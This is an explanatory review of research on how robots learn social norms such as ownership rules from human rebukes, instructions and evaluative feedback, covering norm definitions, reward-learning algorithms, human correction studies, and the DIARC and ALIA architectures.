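# How robots learn norms from human corrections and spoken instruction

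## What it means for a robot to learn a norm from people

Robots that work in homes, hospitals and care homes have to follow many rules that nobody wrote into their software. Researchers call it norm learning when a robot picks up such rules from what people tell it, how they behave, or how they react when it does something wrong.

Suppose a home robot clearing a kitchen table picks up a red mug and moves it towards the bin. The mug's owner, Ana, says "don't do that". The robot can easily stop, but to act on her remark tomorrow it needs a rule, and Ana did not state one. She may object to the robot putting the mug in the bin, or to it touching the mug at all. She may mean only this mug, anything of hers, or anything with coffee still in it. She may be speaking only to the robot, or to the whole household, including the flatmate who asked for a clear table. She may also want the rule to apply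 only while she is drinking from the mug, or always.

A correction is any human response meant to change what a robot is doing or has just done. Ana's correction is a rebuke, because it condemns and forbids the action without stating the rule that the action broke. People often say a little more. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The paper identifies three messages in that remark: the mug is Casey's, the robot should leave this mug alone, and the reason is that it is Casey's.

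### Norms, commands, preferences and task constraints

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not to do a certain action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. Other researchers have both borrowed and disputed this definition. Context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role.

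A year later Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, wrote much the same idea as a list of five slots:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the type of demand, a prescription or a prohibition, and f is its force, which on one proposal runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest prescription. P is prevalence, or how far the community obeys the norm. The robot can infer from Ana's rebuke that D is a prohibition, guess f from her tone of voice, and get a rough idea of A from where its arm was at the time, but it can't fill in S, C or P.

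There may also be no norm to fill in. Ana may be on the phone and want the clatter to stop for a minute. That is a command, which applies only for the moment and need not rest on anything other people would demand. Commands can express norms too, and Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, insist on distinguishing a sentence from the norm it expresses. Or Ana may like the mug where it is, which is a preference. Malle, Bello and Scheutz use coffee to illustrate how preferences differ from norms. Many people take milk in their coffee without demanding that others do, but they expect everyone to get in line at the counter.

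Alternatively, the lid of the bin may be stuck. In that case Ana is pointing out a task constraint, a limit set by the physical world or by what the job requires, and a robot that ignored her would fail without wronging anyone. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference between constraints and norms into a test for software agents. In its simulated cafes and shops, a wall stops an agent from moving, but an agent that breaks a norm completes its move and is then marked with a red cross that everyone can see.

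A common training method blurs these differences. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and Ana's rebuke would count as a penalty. The penalty would have a size but no record of its source. Malle and colleagues point out in the 2020 chapter that such a reward function does not separate other people's personal preferences from a community's norms unless designers add the distinction. A robot trained that way might well spare the mug, but it could not tell a visitor whether the house has a rule about mugs or Ana is fond of this one.

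Even if Ana has a norm in mind, her rebuke is only indirect evidence that the community has it, because a norm is defined by what enough people do and demand, and she is one person. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, say that "enough" will typically mean a majority, though the threshold may vary with the community and the type of norm. The robot has learned that Ana makes a demand, but it has to find out whether her flatmates make it too, or assume that they do. Ana can also be mistaken about her flatmates. The same chapter allows for illusory norms, where a person follows a norm because they wrongly believe that everyone else follows it and expects others to. A robot with one teacher could learn an illusory norm along with the real ones.

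The evidence is sometimes better than this suggests. Most communities already object to throwing away other people's belongings, and a robot may have that rule before it meets Ana. It then learns from her that this mug has an owner, which is a fact rather than a new norm. Tan and colleagues designed their system to make this inference. If it already has a rule against discarding owned objects, and someone forbids it to discard an object that may or may not have an owner, it raises its estimate that the object belongs to somebody.

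### What people do and what they demand

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Ordinary speech uses "norm" for both. Because the two usually coincide, a robot that learns only by watching can confuse them. Malle and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm.

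Their definition requires both compliance and demand. Olson and Forbus object that one can exist without the other, since cheating is quite common but few people would call it permissible. So they record how often people do something separately from how people judge it, and leave either value empty if nobody has supplied it. For instance, they record eating on the bus as something that people rarely do and are allowed not to do.

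Olson and Forbus's definition better suits a robot that learns from corrections. The robot can learn from a rebuke what people demand, but almost nothing about how many of them comply. Ana, for example, may be cross because everybody in her flat throws out everybody else's mugs. Under the stricter definition, which requires a norm to be prevalent, the robot could collect rebukes for a year and still have no grounds to conclude that it had learned a norm. Malle and colleagues themselves note that strong demand sometimes lingers while compliance declines. Prevalence is still useful, but more as evidence than as part of what a norm is, since a robot has reason to doubt a demand that nobody around it seems to honour. A more useful definition of a norm here is a community's standard that an action is required, allowed or forbidden in a given context, however well people live up to it.

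An action's deontic status is how a norm classifies it. Olson and Forbus use three categories from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission: obligatory, optional and impermissible. "Permissible" covers the first two, so a learner can infer more from a rebuke than from silence. Olson and Forbus give the example of a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so the act is evidently permissible, but the newcomer cannot tell whether it is optional or obligatory. If a waiter had scolded the other child, the newcomer could have inferred that it was impermissible. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a study with the physical humanoid robot Pepper, uses a similar set of categories and ties each to a context. In both studies, the software uses a method called Dempster-Shafer theory to attach a margin of uncertainty to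 what it has learned.

Researchers also disagree about whether punishment belongs in the definition. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz reject that requirement, because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to sanction anyone. This matters for robots because people who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe, and where everyone complies there are no rebukes to overhear. A robot won't learn from watching a tidy household that it must not throw away Ana's mug. Unless somebody tells it first, it will find out only after it has picked up the mug to throw it away.

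### Why designers do not program all the norms in advance

A manufacturer would struggle to program every norm into a robot before it ships because there are so many. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle speculated that people know more norms than they know words in their native language, though nobody has counted them. He invited doubters to pick ten random words from a dictionary and see how many norms each brings to mind. Even for a single chore, no designer can list the permissions for every object in every home. Tan and colleagues observe that a robot collecting rubbish should discard an empty soda can but keep an unopened one, and should also keep a cherished photograph.

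Norms also depend on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. They then compared the ten most frequent answers of each kind for each of eight scenes, and found that 70 of the 80 prescriptions (87.5%) and 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%) appeared in only one scene.

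Free recall probably exaggerates how local these norms are, since people type what comes to mind first. When the same group showed 100 participants prescriptions borrowed from other scenes and asked whether they applied, the participants rejected them only about half the time. Prohibitions carried over between scenes much more often than prescriptions, which matters more for Ana's robot because a rebuke expresses a prohibition. Malle advised in 2015 that most declared rules hold in the context where somebody declares them and not necessarily elsewhere. That seems sound for prescriptions, but a robot that applies every "don't" only in the room where it heard it will probably repeat some of its mistakes in other rooms.

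DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), the US military research agency's account of a project that Malle led, says norms are hard to put into a machine partly because there are so many, only a relevant few become active in any one situation, and they are continuously updated. Some norms change slowly, as manners do from one generation to the next, but a household norm can change in an afternoon, as when Ana chips the red mug, buys another, and now wants the red one gone.

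Malle and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the safest approach was for designers to build in a body of legal, moral and social norms, and for the robot then to learn new ones and update the old. They did not want robots to experiment on people to discover what is acceptable. A robot with a narrow job also needs fewer norms. One that works in a care home, for example, does not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten.

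Since then, language models have changed what "built in" can mean, because they have absorbed a great deal of writing about manners and morals. Two recent tests, both in simulation, suggest that this reduces the need to learn from Ana but does not remove it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) as planners for a simulated household agent in 550 scenes, some of which involved respect for other people's belongings. Each scene allowed a considerate and an inconsiderate way to reach the same goal, and the instructions did not mention the norm. The planners reached 67.4% of the goals but complied with 24.7% of the norms. Stating the rule improved compliance, so the models could often follow a norm once it was pointed out. In a further comparison using only Gemini 3 Pro, giving the planner general norms from a large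 database helped less than describing the relevant objects in the scene. The planners' weak point seems to be noticing that a particular mug belongs to someone.

The other test uses norms that no model could have learned beforehand. Li and colleagues invented 50 arbitrary rules, such as a zigzag queue or a zone that one must visit before sitting down, and gave each newcomer 200 steps in a simulated community to work out the rule in force. Afterwards, the strongest language model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes adjusted after sanctions for their own actions but learned little from seeing others sanctioned. The test took place in a grid world where every sanction is immediate and unmistakable, while sanctions in a real kitchen are less prompt and clear. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) complains that artificial agents still need a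 great deal of explicit, unnatural guidance, and that Google Assistant lacks the norm against announcing the weather while he is asleep.

### From a rebuke to a rule

The robot goes through several steps between hearing Ana's remark and acting on it next week, and any of them can fail while the others work. It has to register a signal, which may be a sentence, a score or only a frown. It then has to interpret the signal by working out which action she meant and what deontic status she gave it. It also has to settle the norm's scope, which is the set of actions, objects, people, places and times to which the norm applies. If it draws the scope wider than Ana intended, for example by refusing from then on to throw away anything red, it overgeneralizes. Next it stores the norm, perhaps as a logical rule, a line of text or a changed number in a reward function. To use the norm later, it has to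 recognise that the norm applies in another room and with another mug, and change its plan accordingly. It also needs a way to revise the norm, because the mug may break or a flatmate may move out.

Tan and colleagues filmed a physical Baxter robot going through the whole sequence, though they measured accuracy only in simulation. The robot was clearing a workspace and had begun to throw away a red object when its user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It finished the job without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicted also belonged to that user. A second user then told it to throw away one of the first user's objects, and it refused and apologized. When the second user claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the command, the robot accepted the claim without question and threw the object away.

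## How people teach norms to robots

Ana corrected her robot after it picked up the mug, but she could also have told it beforehand which dishes to leave alone, shown it where the mug goes, or praised it for putting the mug back. Designers often build a robot that learns from only one of these methods. When researchers let people choose, most mix methods and change the mix as they watch the robot improve or fail.

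### Collecting norms and then teaching them

In their 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues proposed that teaching should start from norms that designers have already collected. Researchers would ask members of the community where the robot will work what people should and shouldn't do there. For a nursing robot, they would also consult hospital manuals and training materials and interview staff. They would compile the results into a Starting Norm Base, a large table that assigns certain actions in certain contexts a force from −1 to +1. Most cells stay empty, which the robot takes to mean that the action is irrelevant in that context.

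Members of the community then play a Norm Learning Game with the software. They give it a context and a task, such as delivering a patient's medication from the front desk. The software proposes a series of actions, and the players comment on them. Designers revise the norms and repeat the game in virtual reality with a simulated robot. They deploy a physical robot only once the simulated one behaves reliably.

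A player may need to correct different kinds of mistakes. The robot may have mistaken the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"). It may lack a norm, such as needing the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication. Or it may know the right norms but give them the wrong strength, and so enter a patient's room through an open door when it should have announced itself first. People have words for how strong a norm is, which for prohibitions range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". "Don't do that" alone could refer to any of these mistakes. To limit how much language the software has to interpret, the game's first version makes players choose the type of correction they are giving, which also removes this ambiguity.

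The game is most useful for teaching prohibitions, which a robot can rarely learn by watching and which people also seem slow to mention. When Malle and colleagues showed participants pictures of scenes, the participants listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene and took longer to recognise the prohibitions. The group inferred that people teaching a robot would probably volunteer prescriptions more readily too. A simulated robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone, and its mistakes give people a reason to mention prohibitions. In 2020 this was still a plan that the group had yet to test in full.

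### Choosing between instruction and evaluation

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, Chi and Malle (2023) asked participants to teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and participants could respond with an instruction, which told the robot what to do, or with evaluative feedback, which judged its proposal. Most participants (89.5%) used both.

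Teachers switched strategies according to the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action, and the evidence they had gathered about its progress. They instructed the robot less often as it made fewer inappropriate responses. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023), a conference poster from the same year, added the teacher's emerging trust to these influences.

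It makes sense to teach a robot with instructions at first and simple approval later. If a robot has ten possible actions and chooses a wrong one, "no" rules out only that action, while an instruction identifies the right one. Once the robot mostly gets things right, "yes" is enough. A robot built to accept only scores would therefore miss the instructions early on, when it needs them most.

People want more than two ways to teach a robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 participants videos of two simulated robots learning, one to clean a floor and the other to push a box of medication across a table. Participants saw each robot at an early, a middle and a late stage of learning, and each time wrote down how they would help it learn the task better. The 204 answers included evaluations, demonstrations, corrective advice such as to slow the arm down,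 and information such as where the dirt and the vases were. Some participants chose to hold back so that the robot could work things out alone. Others wanted to give the robot better sensors or remove some of the vases.

The participants could not interact with the robots, one researcher did most of the coding, and the tasks involved few norms beyond not damaging furniture. The answers are therefore better evidence of which kinds of teaching occur to people than of how often people would use each kind. But the participants' wish to supply information matters for norms. A remark like "That's Casey's" gives a robot information rather than an order or a score, and the robot needs some model of ownership to use it.

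Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, formally model two ways of teaching an agent through language. In their model, instructions tell the agent about the desired policy, meaning what to do in each situation, and descriptions tell it about the reward function, meaning what is good or bad about the outcomes. Instructions are better than descriptions only when the agent has little autonomy. By that reasoning, a robot that Ana supervises closely can manage with "leave that mug", but one that tidies the flat while she is out would do better if it knew who owns what.

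### An algorithm that learns from both

If teachers mix instructions and evaluations, the robot needs a way to learn one set of norms from both. Rosen, Hsiung, Chi, Malle and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm for this, described in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*. They represent the norms of a context as a reward function and search for the function under which the teacher's desired behaviour is most likely. A short companion report by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, sets out the mathematics.

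The robot starts with an estimate of how rewarding each situation is:

R(φ(s); w)

Here s is the state the robot is in, the function φ extracts the features of that state that the robot uses, and w is the set of weights the robot has to learn. In the test, the only feature was the colour of the square the robot had entered, so w held one value for each of five colours.

From these rewards the robot calculates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The calculation includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rewards count. A robot with a high γ plans far ahead, and one with a low γ cares mostly about the next step. The robot then turns the values into probabilities:

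π(a | s; w) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The left side is the robot's policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s given its current weights. The sum on the right runs over every action b available to the robot. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action's probability is zero.

When the teacher gives an instruction, the robot stores it and adjusts w to maximise the likelihood of all the instructions so far:

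L(w) = Π π(a_f | s; w), over all pairs (a_f, s) in B

B is the store of past instructions, and a_f is the action the teacher named for state s. The product is large when the robot's own policy would probably have chosen what the teacher recommended.

When the teacher gives an evaluation instead, the robot adjusts the same weights to minimise

ℓ(w) = −f · log π(a | s; w)

where a is the action the robot took and f is the teacher's score, which can be any positive or negative number. Praise makes f positive, and the robot can then reduce ℓ only by making a more probable. Blame makes f negative and pushes the probability down, and a larger score pushes harder.

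The two rules are similar. The logarithm of L is a sum of terms log π(a_f | s; w), so each instruction works like praise with a score of 1 for an action that the robot may not have taken. The robot can therefore learn from both kinds of teaching with one set of weights. A rebuke teaches the robot little by comparison, because a negative score makes one action less likely without indicating which other action should replace it.

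The robot can change the probability of a single move only by adjusting the weights that determine it. If it steps onto a red square and gets a score of −2, it will typically lower the value of red and then tend to avoid red squares everywhere. The choice of features therefore fixes the scope of the norm before the teaching starts. If the robot represented Ana's red mug only by its colour, it would learn to leave all red things alone.

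Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers in a simulated 5-by-10 grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without crossing squares of prohibited colours. When the teachers scored each move by its long-run consequences under the robot's current policy, a robot that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while a short-sighted robot broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. Results were much better with a teacher that scored only the latest move, assumed perfect behaviour afterwards, and added a penalty if the move broke a norm. This scoring matched the way the robot treats each score, as feedback on the move it has just made.

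The researchers then combined that style of evaluation with instruction in seven proportions, from all instruction to all evaluation. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. Rosen and colleagues also found that the robot learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on how it moved through each one.

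The 70% figure is a poor guide to teaching a real robot because it comes from a small grid with faultless teachers who switched between methods at random. Chi and Malle's participants did not switch at random. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that systematic human choices might teach the robot better or faster. That could be true only if the algorithm used the pattern in those choices, but this algorithm treats a score of −2 the same way whatever came before it.

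Like other plain reward functions, this one mixes norms with preferences. In the grid, the goal and the prohibitions are all represented as colours with values, so the robot learns to avoid a colour without learning that anyone forbids it or who does.

Other researchers have tried to get more information from the feedback itself. *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* replaces the single score with free-form remarks, splitting each into approval or disapproval of particular features before inferring what the teacher values. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) consider a wider range of feedback and note that different types may inform one another but may also each have their own bias.

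### When people step in and when they stay silent

Many algorithms that learn from corrections label an action as wrong if the person stops the robot and as fine if she lets it continue. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions behind this practice in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Designers assume that people intervene once the robot strays a certain distance from the goal, however good the robot is, and that people can tell whether it is about to fail. They also assume that people weigh the precision of a correction against the physical effort it takes.

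The researchers used a physical robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Sixty participants each supervised 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm to guide it. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. It took either the shortest path, a "legible" path that exaggerated its direction so that an onlooker could guess the target early, or a misleading path that first headed for other holes. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

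People corrected the competent robot sooner than the poor one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more time. When the arm took a direct or a legible path, people corrected the competent robot after about 13.5 seconds on average, with roughly 15% of its path still to go. They corrected the poor robot about a second later, with less than 5% to go. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly failing.

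Participants also sometimes misjudged when to intervene. They corrected 9.8% of the attempts in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. The paper reports the opposite pattern for missed corrections, with participants letting 11.3% of the poor robot's failures pass, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's.

The figures for missed corrections are hard to accept as printed because they conflict with other figures in the same paper. If people had missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures, failures would make up about a quarter of the attempts they did not correct, but the paper gives 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the paper gives 7.1%. The figures agree almost exactly if the labels on the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent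 robot's, which is the direction the researchers originally predicted.

The possible mix-up affects how a robot should interpret silence. Wang and colleagues advise designers to be more wary of silence towards a highly competent robot, but the figures support the opposite advice under either labelling. A robot that is still bad at its job has less reason to take silence as approval. At least 11% of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were heading for failure, compared with at most 3% of the competent robot's, mainly because the poor robot failed much more often to begin with.

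Legible motion did not significantly improve people's ability to tell success from failure, but with ten participants in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed an effect. More effort was weakly associated with more precise corrections, and the association was even weaker when the poorly performing robot moved legibly. The rule about which shape goes in which hole is also a task constraint, not a norm. People may be less patient with a rude robot than with one that drops a square in the wrong hole.

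### How an error changes the correction

The kind of mistake a robot makes also affects what people say when they step in. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed online participants six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, it added an ingredient correctly. In the other four, it failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, spilled onion outside the bowl, or tipped dishwasher pods into the salad.

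One group of 32 participants had to choose between evaluating the robot as "good" or "bad" and instructing it with commands such as "move forward" or "open gripper". They mostly evaluated successes and gave instructions after errors. They spent longer on errors than on successes, and marked a shorter stretch of video as the part their feedback was about. Another 30 participants typed feedback in their own words. They wrote more about errors than about successes, but didn't spend measurably longer on them.

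The error with the dishwasher pods was an exception. Participants rated it the worst, yet they used the "bad" button more often for it than for the other errors. One explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Participants could not show the robot that people don't eat detergent by moving its arm, and the menu did not let them state a rule.

Of the four errors, this one comes closest to breaking a norm. It suggests a limit to the finding that people instruct after mistakes, which may hold only when the available instructions can express what went wrong. Chi and Malle's participants could tell the robot which action was appropriate, while Huang and colleagues' participants could only steer the robot's gripper. A designer who gives Ana a joystick and a thumbs-down button will probably get a lot of thumbs-down about the mug, and may wrongly conclude that she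 prefers criticizing the robot to instructing it.

Even in free text, many participants said only what was wrong, for example that pods do not belong in the salad, and not what the robot should do instead. A few encouraged the robot after it missed the tomatoes, with remarks like "you'll get it next time". A program that scored such remarks for friendliness would record them as praise for the failed grip.

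### Reading a remark in the light of what the teacher saw

The same words can mean different things depending on what the teacher has just watched. Hilpert and colleagues found that people sometimes judge a robot against the task and sometimes against its own earlier attempts, so "good" may mean that the action was right or only that it was less wrong than the last one. If a robot breaks two vases and then bumps into a third without breaking it, the teacher may say "better", but the robot should not conclude that bumping into vases is allowed.

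Teaching by language also depends on how much the teacher knows about what the learner can see. *Show or Tell? (2020)* describes an online game in which one player taught another which objects to collect, either through chat messages or by playing while the other watched. Limiting teachers' access to what the learner could see made language less effective but didn't harm demonstration, although language seemed better for conveying nuanced concepts. For example, Ana may say "not that one" without realising that the robot's camera shows three red mugs, so the robot may not know which one she means.

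A learner could take account of all this by asking how likely the teacher was to make a given remark under each norm she might have in mind, given what had just happened in front of her. In the notation of probability,

P(n | u, h) ∝ P(u | n, h) · P(n | h)

where n is a candidate norm, u is the teacher's remark or her silence, and h is the recent history as she saw it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is where the findings about human teachers would go. It would be fairly high, for instance, for silence towards a clumsy robot even when the robot is doing something wrong.

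Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use h when it interprets a score. To include h, a robot would have to store not only the remark and the action but also its last several attempts, which of them the teacher had watched, and the ways she could respond at the time.

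## Learning a rule from a single spoken instruction

Ana could save her robot much of this guesswork by stating the rule herself, for example "Never throw away a mug that belongs to someone." The sentence specifies the action, the objects and the deontic status (forbidden). The robot still has to turn the sound into words and the words into a form it can reason with, store the rule, and check it the next time it clears a table. Researchers call this one-shot learning when the robot needs only one instruction or example and can use what it learned immediately.

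*Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Scheutz, Krause and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated one-shot learning on two physical robots. Both ran DIARC, a software architecture developed at Tufts University that connects hearing, language, vision, reasoning and movement. Each of these is a separate component with its own memory, but they all exchange messages as logical expressions, so a fact that the robot hears can change what it looks for with its camera.

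### Following one sentence through DIARC

In one demonstration, a person says "Pick up the knife by the handle" to a robot that can recognise a knife but has never come across the word "handle".

The speech recogniser compares the sounds with those it has stored. It finds nothing close enough to "handle", so it saves the recording as a new word and labels it UT1, for "unknown token 1". It passes on the text "Pick up the knife by the UT1".

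The parser then works out the grammar and the meaning together. Its dictionary gives each known word a grammatical type and a fragment of logic. UT1 has no entry, but the word before it is "the", which has to be followed by a noun, so the parser treats UT1 as a noun. The result is

pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife))

The robot says "OK" at this point because it has recognised a command, although it can't yet carry it out. The component that manages goals starts the pick-up action and requests a place to grip on the UT1 part of the knife. The vision component builds every search from its existing detectors for properties such as colours and shapes, and none of them covers UT1. The search fails, so the action fails too, and the robot asks, "But what is a handle?" It has no spelling for the new word, so it plays back a recording of the person saying "handle".

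The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." This time the recogniser matches the word to UT1. The dialogue component treats the sentence as a description of something visible, and the robot stores

looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife))

in its knowledge base. The vision component automatically receives every new fact of the form looksLike(X, Y), and it links UT1 to its detectors for "orange", "knife" and "part of". When the person repeats the original command, the search succeeds and the robot picks up the knife by its handle.

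In the other demonstration, a person taught the robot an action, the squat. The person announced the lesson and told the robot to raise its hands, crouch, stand up and lower its hands. The robot recorded these steps as a script under the new word and ran it when the person asked for a squat.

Scheutz and colleagues report that both robots succeeded almost every time when people repeated the command after the lesson, but they don't say how many times anyone tried. They published uncut videos instead of a larger test, arguing that testing a sample of definitions would add nothing to the proof that the method is correct, just as multiplying a few numbers adds nothing to the proof that a multiplication algorithm is correct. This argument is reasonable for the logic, but it doesn't cover the robot's hearing or vision, and they accept that what a robot has learned is only as reliable as the detectors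 and motions it draws on. Errors there could matter a great deal for a prohibition, because a robot that misses the word "never" learns the opposite of what Ana said.

### Whether the same route works for norms

A norm could pass through the same components. Ana's sentence might become a stored statement that throwing away X is forbidden whenever X is a mug and has an owner. According to Scheutz, Williams and colleagues in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, such a statement would take effect after the robot selects an action. The robot first checks that the action is not forbidden and would not put the robot into a forbidden state. It then checks practical conditions, such as whether the object is within reach.

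The overview lists norms among the things DIARC can learn from a single instruction, but its worked example of learning is again the knife handle. Although the architecture clearly has a place for norms, the two papers provide evidence only about objects and actions. Neither shows a person teaching a robot a prohibition and the robot then declining to act.

The closest the overview comes is a type of rule that links what the robot perceives, and the context it is in, to an action that makes sense there:

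f ∧ c ⇒ a, with confidence [α, β]

In this rule, f stands for the perceived features, c for the context and a for the action. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, show how certain the rule is. [1, 1] means that the rule definitely holds, and [0, 1] means that the robot doesn't know whether it holds. The example is again a knife, which the robot should grip by the handle when using it and by the blade when handing it to someone. This is close to a norm, because handing over a knife blade first is bad manners as well as dangerous. But a rule of this type specifies only which action suits the situation. It doesn't record that other people demand the action, which is what separates a norm from good technique.

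Two features of DIARC's one-shot learning that work well for handles would also need to change for norms. First, Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot should apply "the orange part is the handle" only to the knife in front of it, because other knives have handles of other colours. Ana's rule, however, is meant for mugs the robot has never seen. Second, the system only adds knowledge and never alters what is already there, which makes lessons easy to copy between robots. But a new norm often conflicts with an old one. If the robot already has an instruction to clear everything off the table, adding Ana's rule leaves it with two conflicting instructions.

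Teaching tasks by speech also increases the number of norms a robot needs. Scheutz observes in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* that people leave out of their instructions whatever they assume a reasonable person would know. Somebody who tells a robot to build a fence won't add that it must not dismantle the neighbour's fence for the wood. Scheutz expects people to leave out more when a robot understands language and looks humanlike, because they will assume it has background knowledge that it lacks. He ran no experiment to test this argument, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that simulated household planners broke most of the norms their instructions left unstated.

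### Prohibitions and permissions in ALIA

Connell (2019), in *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior*, showed a physical robot accepting a spoken prohibition. His architecture, ALIA, ran on a laptop connected to the small robot, which had two wheels, a gripper and a lift. He considered another architecture, DIARC, impressive but was unsure whether it could extend to social conventions.

ALIA turns spoken advice into rules, which derive facts from other facts, and operators, which connect a trigger to a series of actions. For example, "To cha-cha drive forward then drive backwards" creates an operator that responds to the command "cha-cha". Each operator also has a preference value, which affects how likely the robot is to choose it over the alternatives. The teacher's wording sets this value, which is 1 by default, 0.8 for "you could" and 1.2 for "you must always".

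To teach a prohibition, Connell told the robot, "You should never grab a person but instead say I'm not allowed to". This works because ALIA handles every command in three stages. In the first and last stages, the robot runs every operator that matches. In the middle stage, which carries out the command, it tries suitable operators one at a time until one succeeds. ALIA attaches the prohibition to the first stage, so the robot can't skip it by choosing another way of grabbing. When a command would have the robot grab a person, it says "I'm not allowed to" and then abandons the command.

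The robot could not reliably recognize a person with its sensors, so Connell told it that every girl is a person and that Mary is a girl, then ordered it to grab Mary. The robot thus applied a norm about a category to an individual whom the norm did not mention. Ana's robot needs the same kind of inference to get from "a mug that belongs to someone" to the red mug. ALIA limits such reasoning to two steps to prevent endless deductions, so a prohibition that depends on a longer chain could fail to take effect.

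Connell also told the robot, "If Rick tells you to do something don't but instead complain". The rule requires only the speaker's identity, which ALIA records before acting on each command. Afterwards the robot refused Rick's commands but obeyed other people's.

Connell illustrated all this with a video but reported no success rates. His speech recogniser accepted only certain phrasings. This kept it from transcribing "pick up the block" as "peacock the block", but teachers had to word their advice in ways he had anticipated.

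ALIA stores a prohibition as a trigger and a response. Connell supplied the words the robot uses to say that it is not allowed to grab people. The robot does not separately record whether an action is forbidden, permitted or required, so it has no such record to compare with what another teacher says. Connell suggests that a remark like "Hey, stop that!" could adjust an operator's preference value, though he did not demonstrate this. Lowering the value would make the robot less likely to repeat the action, but it would still have to work out which rule the action broke.

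### Turning sentences into norm frames

Olson and Forbus designed a program that does keep a separate record of each norm, along with the evidence for it. The program reads typed sentences and does not control a robot, so it cannot stop an action as ALIA can.

The robot records the rule as a norm frame, a data structure with four slots: behavior, context, evaluation and prevalence. Evaluation holds the behavior's deontic status, meaning whether it is required, permitted or forbidden. Prevalence holds how often people do it, on a scale from "never" to "continuously". A frame needs a behavior and at least an evaluation or a prevalence. "You should not eat in the bathroom" fills behavior, context and evaluation, while "People often sing at recitals" fills behavior, context and prevalence.

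The program fills the slots by parsing the sentence and looking for the parts that a norm should have. This helps it interpret ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", the verb might refer to a person running or to water running. The program looks for a human action after "you can", so it rejects the second meaning.

The system determines deontic status from the verb. "Should", "must" and "ought to" mean obligatory, "can" and "may" mean optional, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" mean impermissible. In strict logic, "you can eat here" leaves open whether eating is required. Olson and Forbus argue that a speaker who thought it was required would have said so, so they treat "can" as optional.

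They also treat a bare command as an obligation, which is riskier. The program interpreted "Walk in the hallway" as an obligation to walk there, but a teacher who says this to a child usually means that running is forbidden. It would likewise treat "Put the mug in the kitchen" as a standing duty, though Ana may want it done only once.

The context slot can similarly give a rule the wrong scope. If a sentence names no place, the program fills the slot with its most general concept of a location. This works for "You should not steal". But people often leave out the place because they are standing in it, and the program would give "Do not touch the mug" the same unlimited location. The slots also hold only simple actions and locations, so there is no slot for Ana's condition that the mug must belong to someone, or for "while I'm drinking from it". Olson and Forbus include more sophisticated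 descriptions of actions and contexts in their future work.

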